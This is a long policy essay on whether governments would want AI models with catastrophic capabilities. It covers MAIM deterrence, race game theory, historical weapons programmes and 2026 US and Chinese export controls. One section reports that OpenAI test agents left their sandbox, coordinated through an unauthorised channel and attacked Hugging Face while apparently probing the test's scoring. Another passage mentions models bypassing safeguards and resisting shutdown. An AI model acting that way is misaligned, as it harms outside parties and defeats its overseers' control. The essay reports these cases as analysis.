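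A dangerous model would be harder to use as a deterrent than a nuclear bomb, even if it were cheaper, because a threat works only if the enemy believes it, and AI is much harder to display. Foreign seismographs recorded North Korea's nuclear tests, and the tests didn't make its remaining weapons less effective. But a government that demonstrated a cyberattack would show defenders which flaws to fix. If it only claimed to have such a model, its enemies might not believe it.

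North Korea would also suffer from some of the harms it could threaten. It has few computers connected to the internet, so a worldwide cyberattack would hurt it less than it would hurt most countries. But it earns money by stealing cryptocurrency, and it needs working exchanges to steal from and to cash out. It is badly placed to cope with an epidemic, and it closed its borders in January 2020 and kept them largely shut for more than three years. The regime can decide whether to launch a nuclear missile, but it would not have that control over a contagious disease or a model that had escaped its operators.

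Deterrence is therefore a plausible reason for an isolated regime to want an attack model it can control, but not one that nobody can control.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union did, however, build weapons that it could not have fully controlled after using them. In 1972, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and it was one of the treaty's three official custodians. It then expanded a secret biological weapons programme that became the largest in history. By the late 1980s, the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, many of them in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

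Some of the work involved smallpox and plague, which spread from person to person. The Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox, and after the disease was declared eradicated in 1980, governments everywhere stopped routine vaccination. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that planners meant to use contagious agents only against distant targets. Distance would have delayed an epidemic, but smallpox released in the United States could still eventually have reached Soviet cities full of people with no immunity.

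Several motives kept the programme going. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials believed that it was still developing them in secret. Military leaders wanted every kind of weapon in reserve for a total war, in which infection at home might have been a minor concern. Leading biologists saw the programme as a way to get money for modern research. The convention provided for no inspections, so the government could promise to give up the weapons while keeping them.

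The programme stayed secret for a long time. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, but Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the deaths. Western governments did not learn the programme's real size until another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Much of what outsiders know still comes from defectors, whose accounts of particular weapons are hard to check.

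The Soviet biological weapons program is the hardest case for the view that governments will avoid weapons that endanger themselves. Soviet leaders accepted the danger for about two decades, despite a ban they had helped write, partly because they assumed the United States was cheating. They did not want the agents to spread in peacetime, and they kept them in guarded laboratories and told almost nobody, but anthrax still leaked at Sverdlovsk.

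### Owning a model and wanting it to exist

The four arguments lead to different conclusions about a ban. A ban that reliably stopped everyone would satisfy governments that worry about depending on a foreign frontier model and those that worry about a Chinese or American one. A government that wants an advantage or a deterrent would have to give that up, and the Soviet case suggests that such a government may sign the ban and cheat.

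Amodei accepts that the difficulty is making agreements reliable. He wants agreements with authoritarian states either to have strong verification or to be narrow enough that a state that cheated would not gain an existential military advantage. He thinks a broad limit on the speed of AI development would be much harder to agree on, because a government could gain so much by breaking it.

None of these arguments gives a government a reason to want a catastrophic model to be available to everyone. An intelligence service loses its advantage when its targets have the same tool, and a deterrent is worth little if any criminal group can carry out the threat. Leicht doubts that the United States would even sell Europe the chips for a model like Fable, because the US government considered Fable's hacking ability too dangerous for the open market and could not control a European copy.

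China's support for open-weight models is the main evidence against this. Its government has allowed companies to publish models that are useful for hacking, and in July 2026 it gathered 29 countries in Shanghai to found an organisation that will promote Chinese AI abroad. Publishing models wins customers and influence, and a government may accept some danger to gain them. But Chinese regulators have begun to draft rules on how companies release open models, so the policy may not cover models that Beijing considers catastrophic.

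The arguments are even weaker as reasons to want an uncontrollable model. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while treating Chinese systems as obedient tools of the Chinese state. This is not quite fair, since Amodei lists loss of control among the dangers of a Chinese lead. But Bauschard is right that the military argument depends on obedience, because a drone force that ignores its commanders doesn't give them military dominance.

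A government could end up with an uncontrollable model without wanting one, if it believes that it can control what it is building or that waiting is more dangerous than going ahead. Fear of a rival makes both beliefs more tempting and gives its developers less time to check whether they are true.

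## The view that rival governments would be threatened too

Even a government that wants to own a catastrophic model might prefer that nobody had one. Three separate arguments support this view, and they differ in whether the model would also endanger the government that built it.

### Public models, escaped models and rivals' models

If a model that can disable power grids reaches the public, its users can attack the country that made it as easily as any other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect attackers to have the advantage, both in cyberattacks on infrastructure that runs on old software and in attacks with engineered diseases. Rival governments therefore have a common interest in keeping such models away from the public. This gives them a reason to guard a model, but a government that trusted its own security might still build one.

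A model that escapes human control also endangers everyone, including its maker. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider this the new danger in an AI race, since past arms races carried only the risks of falling behind and of war. They write about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and fear it could end up ruling over states. Protecting the model's weights from theft would not remove this danger. Rival governments therefore share an interest in nobody building such a model until developers know how to control it, though their leaders may not recognise this.

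A model that stays secret and under its owner's control threatens only the owner's enemies. The American government has good reason to want a model that can disable Chinese air defences, and China has good reason to fear one. Each government would like to stop the other's project and continue its own. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin would stand by if an American monopoly on power were imminent, and says that Putin has little chance of getting the technology first.

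The owner could still suffer indirectly, because its rivals might go to war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. A government might also attack early if it thought AI was about to make its nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. But a government may act on a mistaken fear, and its rival has to allow for that.

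### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases a proposal on this danger of a violent reaction. It was published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a race for AI dominance endangers all states. If the leading state loses control of its model, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

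Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They think it already exists, because sabotage is fairly easy. A frontier project depends on huge data centres that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. A state that expects its rivals to disable its project has less reason to make a bid for dominance.

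They describe responses that escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a wider war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, which would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service. Governments would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

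They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research for the next generation of AI. If this made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. They think developers who pursued this at full speed would probably lose control of the AI.

They do not expect governments to give up dangerous models voluntarily. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and they fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. Their paper therefore supports both the claim that rivals would feel threatened and the claim that governments would want such models.

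### The case for keeping capability from rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues use "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think all nations, even those that threaten each other's AI projects, share an interest in limiting what these actors can do with AI. Deterrence also depends on these limits, because a group that doesn't weigh costs against gains will not respond to threats.

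They propose three kinds of control. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and track each chip, as they do with enriched uranium. Developers would protect the weights of their most dangerous models from thieves and from their own staff. Companies would also check their customers and refuse malicious requests, as some DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

Tracking AI chips would do little to stop a small group that only wants a downloaded model's help with a single weapon, so protecting the weights matters more against such a group. Protecting them can conflict with deterrence between great powers. A defender of MAIM, commenting on a critical essay, counts stealing a rival's weights as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. But the theft would also create another copy that could leak.

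### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A government can only sabotage a project it has noticed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres may be poor guides to progress, because a breakthrough in methods might not show up in either. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack.

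Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that the inspections they propose would improve it. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this argument circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a credible threat to obtain the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with spying and develop into inspections, because governments would rather see each other's projects than race blindly. This would work only if spies could see enough at the start.

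It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI advances gradually, so a rival may never find one step that justifies a response. MIRI adds that fully automated research would be a very late trigger, and that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model can do. OpenAI already rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, and a foreign government would struggle to judge how close that is to the threshold.

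Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because both sides would recognise the collapse of a power grid, but they could easily disagree about whether a research project had become intolerable.

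Even a well-timed attack might not stop the project. MIRI thinks sabotage would usually only delay it, because developers can return to a saved copy of the model or move to other machines. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other but never halted AI development. If a delay is not enough to deter a state, its rival has to threaten something worse. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

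An attack could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also says that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, while MAIM rewards striking first.

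Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their scheme aims to prevent a project, so it doesn't need the conditions that make nuclear retaliation work. They think the danger of escalation comes from superintelligence itself, and that a known series of limited responses would reduce that danger. Sabotage could also be useful without stopping a project, by making it slower and more expensive.

Mazarr disagrees more fundamentally. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. He wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to prepare their societies to withstand AI-related harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. If resilience worked, governments would have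 less to fear from a rival's model, but also less reason to stop one another from building one.

The critics give good reasons to doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project. Their objections are much weaker against the claim that governments would feel threatened, and some depend on governments being frightened enough to attack by mistake. The strikes on commercial AI infrastructure during the 2026 conflict with Iran happened in wartime, so they are little evidence of what a state would risk in peacetime.

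### When a state would gain from having the model

A simple calculation can show how these fears affect the decision to build. The numbers are only an illustration. Let *V* be what a state gains from being the only owner of a catastrophic model, *L* what it loses if the model leaks or escapes, and *p* the probability that this happens. Then the state wants the model only if

*V* > *p* × *L*

With *V* = 10 and *L* = 1,000, the break-even probability is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. At any higher risk, the state would be better off if the model didn't exist. The table gives the break-even probability under other assumptions.

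| Assumption | The state builds if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| It considers only its own model | 1% |
| A rival will build anyway, with a risk *q* of a leak or escape | *q* plus 2 percentage points |
| Leaders think *p* is a tenth of its true value | 10% |
| Leaders count only a tenth of the loss | 10% |
| Leaders make both of these misjudgements | 100% |

For the second row, suppose that only the first to finish gets the model, and that the state will finish first if it builds. If it holds back, its rival gets the model and the state loses *D* = 10 by being at the rival's mercy. The two choices are then worth:

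building: *V* − *pL*

holding back: −*D* − *qL*

The state builds if *V* + *D* is greater than (*p* − *q*) × *L*. If the two projects are equally risky, the right side is zero and the state builds however large the disaster might be. If both carry a 50% risk, for example, it expects to lose 490 by building and 510 by holding back. A state that considers itself more careful than its rival will be even more willing to build.

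Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a more detailed model of a race. He concludes that neither a larger shared catastrophe nor smaller accidents along the way would deter the competitors. His result depends on assuming that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival keeps going whatever the state does. Wildeford and Delaney question the first assumption, because the loser might steal the model or still have usable nuclear weapons.

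*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) questions the second. In its example, a state estimates a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. Both countries would then prefer that neither built the model, but each would build it if the other did. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a race, and the result depends on what each country expects the other to do. In the example, the 10% risk amounts to an expected loss of 100 for a gain of 10, so both countries would do much better with restraint.

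*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also allows that the harms of a race could exceed the benefits of winning it, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Tan thinks such cooperation is possible before a race begins but not once it is under way. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush to beat China could lead China to start racing.

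Leaders who underrate *p* will build a model they would reject if they knew the true risk. If they believe *p* is 0.5% and it is really 5%, they expect a loss of 5 when the true expected loss is 50. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly refused to accept more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. In the formula, a state with that limit would treat the loss as more than 300,000 times the gain.

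Leaders will also build too readily if other people, such as those in other countries or future generations, bear most of the loss. Tan suggests making whoever deploys a dangerous model liable for the harm, or making the winner share the benefits. No court could easily impose that liability on a great power. Sharing the benefits is more promising for governments because it reduces both the gain from winning and the fear of losing.

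A single *p* also combines two different dangers. A hacking model is likely to have open-weight equivalents within months, but it might cause only limited harm, and its owner could benefit from using it first. A model's escape might be much less likely but far more destructive. The calculation therefore gives a government much more reason to avoid an uncontrollable model than to avoid a strong hacking model.

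### The Hugging Face incident

Nobody has a reliable estimate of *p*, but an incident in July 2026 showed that a leading developer can fail to contain its own models. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents during a test of their hacking skills, but some of them attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

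METR, which investigated the incident, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The incident is strong evidence that a developer may not notice immediately when its models leave a test environment. It is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, the harm was limited, and the company eventually contained them. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents were trying to escape human control permanently.

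But a government could not assume it would do better. OpenAI has some of the world's most experienced AI researchers, and Anthropic has also reported incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Fewer outsiders would be able to notice a problem in a secret military project, and the project's managers might be reluctant to report one. If *L* is a hundred times *V*, as in the illustration, even a 2% chance of a serious failure is too high.

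### Biological weapons and nuclear proliferation

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The country had worked on such weapons since the Second World War and had tested them over large areas of the Pacific. Nixon said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

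The United States could give up biological weapons with little loss of military power because its nuclear weapons could deter an attack. Advisers, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, warned that American research could show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Public opposition to chemical and biological weapons had also grown after thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah in 1968. Nixon did not need a treaty or inspections, because he thought the country would be safer without the weapons whatever its rivals did.

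In the calculation, *V* was small and the weapons were likely to spread. A frontier model is harder to give up because it has many other uses, although a government could keep the civilian uses and renounce work on attacks. The decision did not restrain the Soviet Union, which went on to expand its own biological programme in secret.

American and Soviet cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons was more mutual. In August 1967, while supporting opposite sides in the Vietnam War, the two governments presented identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. After India's nuclear test in 1974, both helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1977, Soviet intelligence found signs that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test, and Moscow alerted Washington. Both governments pressured South Africa, which abandoned the test but later built a few bombs.

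The treaty was easier for the United States and the Soviet Union to accept because it let them keep their own weapons. Each feared particular newcomers. China had tested a bomb in 1964, and the Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany. To reach agreement, the United States had to drop a plan for a NATO nuclear force that would have included the West Germans. Inspectors could check compliance because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can measure and guard.

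The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from others while each built up an arsenal that threatened its rival. Together they had roughly 39,000 warheads in 1968 and more than 60,000 in 1986. This suggests that the United States and China could work together to keep models with catastrophic capabilities from terrorist groups without agreeing to give up their own.

Such cooperation would be harder with AI, because governments can guard uranium but cannot recover a model once its weights have spread. Nuclear history also has no close precedent for losing control of an AI, since a warhead does not act on its own. An agreement to address that danger would require both governments to limit their own projects, which the non-proliferation treaty did not require of its two main sponsors.

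### What would refute the view

A state may build a model it wishes nobody had, so spending on frontier AI would not refute the view. This also makes the view hard to test, because its supporters can attribute almost any arms build-up to fear.

A better test would be whether the United States and China would accept a ban that both could verify. If either refused such a ban when it bound both equally and still allowed safe civilian models, that would be strong evidence that it valued owning a model with catastrophic capabilities more than it feared the alternatives. Refusing a ban without inspections would be much weaker evidence, because the government might expect its rival to cheat.

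The argument from public access would fail if defenders became strong enough that publishing the model did little harm. It would also be wrong about governments' motives if a government knowingly allowed publication after its own experts had judged the model capable of catastrophe, without a plausible claim that the benefits outweighed the danger to its own people.

The argument from loss of control would weaken if developers contained several generations of much more capable models while independent testers tried hard to make them escape. It would also weaken if a government went ahead with a model that its own experts considered uncontrollable, even though no rival was close to building one. The view would gain support if governments restricted their own companies' most dangerous models and lost significant money or influence by doing so.

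## How governments acted when models became dangerous

In 2026, the American and Chinese governments both had to decide what to do about domestic models that were becoming very good at hacking. The two views of what governments want predict different behaviour, so these decisions can be used to test them.

A government that fears a model with catastrophic capabilities being built at all would probably limit development at home, for instance by capping training runs or ordering a company to stop one. If it fears only the model's spread, it would probably let its companies build the model but restrict who can use or copy it. If it values the model, it would probably let its own agencies and companies use it but deny it to foreigners.

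A government could ban exports of a model because it fears the model's spread or because it wants to keep an asset, so the details of the ban are better evidence of the motive than the ban itself. Criminals live in every country, so a government worried about misuse has reason to restrict risky users at home too, and to relax the rules once safeguards improve. A government protecting an asset might refuse to export even a harmless model if it is valuable enough. Some observers suspect a different motive in China, where the Communist Party might protect its control by restricting models that citizens could use to get around censorship or organise a revolt.

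If a government stopped its own companies from building a model while a rival carried on, that would be strong evidence that it feared the model's existence. Letting them continue would be weaker evidence that it had no such fear, since a state may build a model it wishes nobody had.

### The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Woodward and Rogoyski, who rely partly on a law firm's analysis, report that the letter covered any transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person, including foreigners working legally in the United States. The department reportedly acted because a way around the models' safeguards let users find unknown security flaws and produce working attack code. Anthropic could not quickly sort its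 users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Another letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Apart from these groups, only approved American institutions could use it. On 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, Anthropic restored foreign access to Fable with tighter safeguards.

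The order left Americans legally free to use both models, although an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness. Officials may have been protecting an asset from foreigners, but the exemption is equally consistent with Leicht's explanation that they chose export controls because they were the quickest tool available.

Fable's return is better evidence of motive. The model was about as valuable on 1 July as it had been on 12 June, but its safeguards had improved, which matters much more to a government that fears misuse. Political pressure could also explain the return. The shutdown had cut off businesses and government users in allied countries, and French president Emmanuel Macron had warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

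Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much each step should count:

new odds of misuse over asset = old odds × (chance of the action if the government fears misuse ÷ chance if it prizes the asset)

Suppose a government would have sent the first letter 80% of the time whether it feared misuse or prized the asset. The letter then does not help to distinguish the two motives. Suppose also that a government that feared misuse had a 60% chance of allowing Fable back, and one that prized the asset had a 20% chance. Allowing it back would then triple the odds that the motive was fear of misuse. If pressure from allies and customers raised the 20% to 40%, those odds would rise by only half. These percentages are invented, but they show why the reversal is better evidence of motive than the first letter, and why it is still weak evidence.

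The exemption for Anthropic's employees suggests that the department had not meant to hold back development, which bears on whether the government feared the model's existence. The order could have slowed work on the next model by keeping foreign researchers away from their own company's best one, but the department removed that obstacle for Mythos within two weeks.

In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and officials had largely dropped the controls by 2000. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed model weights under export control for the first time. Its rule covered the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and favoured 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before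 its main obligations took effect.

The June order went further than these precedents in one respect, because the government had never before enforced export controls on access to a running AI model. The government published no criteria for doing so. A separate executive order in June created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Fear that dangerous models will spread explains these arrangements better than it explains the letter to Anthropic, because they can keep a dangerous model from Americans as well as foreigners.

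### A voluntary accord and no slowdown

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it morally binding.

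On the same day, Trump, who had already rejected a slowdown, vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord may make companies more careful, but it does not stop them from building a more dangerous model. OpenAI made its own decision to pause a large reinforcement-learning run that summer.

The American government therefore did not act as though it feared the existence of a catastrophic model. This is only moderate evidence that it wants one. Trump may doubt that AI is as dangerous as critics claim, in which case his refusal to slow down does not show what he would do if he believed them. He may also expect China to keep developing AI regardless of what the United States does.

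### Openness and control in China

The Chinese government started from a different position, because Chinese companies had built their international reputation on models that anyone could download. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) concluded that state support had played a substantial role in this success but that nobody could be sure it would continue.

By July 2026, there were signs that China might limit foreign access to its best AI models. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy, expected that China "may make the same calculation as the US" once open models approach the risks of Mythos (Shen, 2026). Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed such limits with major AI companies, including for unreleased models. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the Financial Times then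 reported that the Commerce Ministry was consulting companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) on whether to stop foreigners from downloading model weights. Foreign customers could still have used the models online.

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, during these consultations. He called for China to encourage open source, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that he went straight on to strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. In Chinese official language, "control" means more than keeping an AI system from going rogue, but Webster thinks it certainly includes that. Some listeners still concluded that Xi had endorsed open-weight models whatever the risks.

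Webster thinks the speech shows a tension that the government had not yet resolved. He also reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not, so officials must not have considered those models an unacceptable risk. His inference is fair for those three models, but not for later and more capable ones.

Chinese technical experts had been writing about catastrophic risks for some time. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which two organisations under the national internet regulator published in September 2025. The framework covered the misuse of open models, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It also kept the Communist Party's long-standing focus on "information content risks", which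 include politically unwelcome material. It was not binding, but researchers and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, had helped write it, and Sheehan and Singer thought it might preview future standards.

A third version followed in September 2026. According to the Bulgarian news article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, it was the first to warn officially that the most powerful models could bypass their safeguards and resist being switched off. The warning shows that the government's advisers were concerned about loss of control, but not that leaders would give up a model to avoid it.

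### The draft export controls of October

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 licence requirements. The public could comment until 15 November, but companies had to start registering exports of all 40 technologies immediately. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this registration requirement in earlier revisions, and thinks Beijing wants better information before deciding what to license.

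One proposed Chinese export ban covers AI that generates and alters malicious code. AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would need a licence. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026), the Commerce Ministry warned that such tools could be used to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. If non-state actors or malicious entities got them, they could threaten both China's security and everyone else's. The ministry also wanted to ensure that AI always stays under human control. Its concern about non-state actors is close to the common interest that Hendrycks and colleagues think rival governments have in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists.

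The rules on large models fit that explanation less well. According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026), they would restrict exports of the core technology of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures including performance, usage and safety. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are above the size limit. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about a fifth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and the same as the threshold in the abandoned American rule.

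Reports differ on China's export rules for AI models trained on "important data", which includes information whose leak might endanger national security or social stability. The Straits Times describes restrictions on exporting such models if they are very large or highly ranked. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo* describes a ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and separate restrictions on the largest and most capable models.

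A model that ranks highly for popularity or safety is valuable but not especially dangerous, so the top-ten rule looks more like an attempt to protect an asset than to prevent misuse. So does the interim registration rule, which applies when a foreign company acquires the technology or takes control of its owner. China has recently used the catalogue mainly to protect its lead in technologies such as rare-earth processing, which ChinaTalk calls "weaponizable dependencies". The same draft also covers solar panels and gene therapies, which are unrelated to hacking.

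Under the exemptions, foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. That suits a government worried about misuse, because the Chinese provider can monitor its users, but it also lets China sell the service while keeping the weights. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would generally count as an export, though licensing would be easier if the Chinese provider owned those computers.

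The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source AI, and it does not plan to control technology that is already public. A government that mainly feared misuse would be especially strict about open weights, and one that wanted to keep its best technology would also be strict about them. The promise makes more sense as a way to keep foreign developers using Chinese models. The ministry also offers additional help to members of the new AI cooperation organisation that China founded in July. How much the promise means depends on whether officials would really grant an automatic licence for the weights of a model above the thresholds.

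Even the strictest version of these rules would let Chinese companies build such models and use them at home, and a ban on exporting malicious code generators would not prevent the Chinese army from owning one. In early November, China's main economic planning body promised to speed up safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers and to build in security measures during development. Such standards could make models safer, but they would not limit how capable models become.

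### Filtered models and withheld weights

Chinese companies began changing their releases before the draft rules took effect. On 24 October, eight days after the announcement, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general programming material. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express. Nobody has independently verified the results.

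If the scores are shares of tasks completed, the filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so the weights Moonshot published in November were more useful to hackers than the ones they replaced. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An open model can become much more dangerous and still meet that aim, as long as closed models are better at hacking.

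Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Yao Shunyu, its chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Of the three decisions, only this one keeps a leading model off other people's computers. It also helps Alibaba sell access to the model, so safety may not have been the main reason.

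When these precautions began, few Chinese models had published safety test results. The Bulgarian article cites an October count by SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with such results. Developers may have tested some of the others without publishing the results. For example, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for such risks.

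### DeepSeek's three release levels

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 by publishing its *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will assign each model a separate level in each area, so a mediocre general model could face strict rules if it was unusually good at hacking.

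| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish them |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; possibly a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek documents a sufficient safety margin below its red lines |

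ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the details of the levels. DeepSeek's red lines are the levels of risk it considers unacceptable, and it bases them mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion. According to Inc. Russia, if an L3 model fails the analysis, the company may delay it, replace it with another version or limit particular abilities. DeepSeek could still offer the model through its own website, because online access is a separate decision under the policy.

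Testing a model without guardrails is an improvement, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the guardrails. But the levels measure a model against its competitors instead of against a fixed amount of danger. Because Chinese models usually trail American ones, DeepSeek may rarely build one that counts as L3. If the best closed model could help a non-expert make a known pathogen, and DeepSeek's slightly weaker model could too, DeepSeek would classify its model as L2, although the danger to the public would be much the same. Once someone else had published a stronger model, the next DeepSeek model with that ability could even be L1.

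This makes some sense, because a slightly weaker model adds little to what an attacker can already download. But each company could use the others' releases to justify its own. DeepSeek might still catch such a model in its L2 analysis, depending on where it draws its red lines and how independent its reviewers are. According to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, the company has set up an ethics committee of at least seven members, which may include outside experts, and will review the policy at least once a year.

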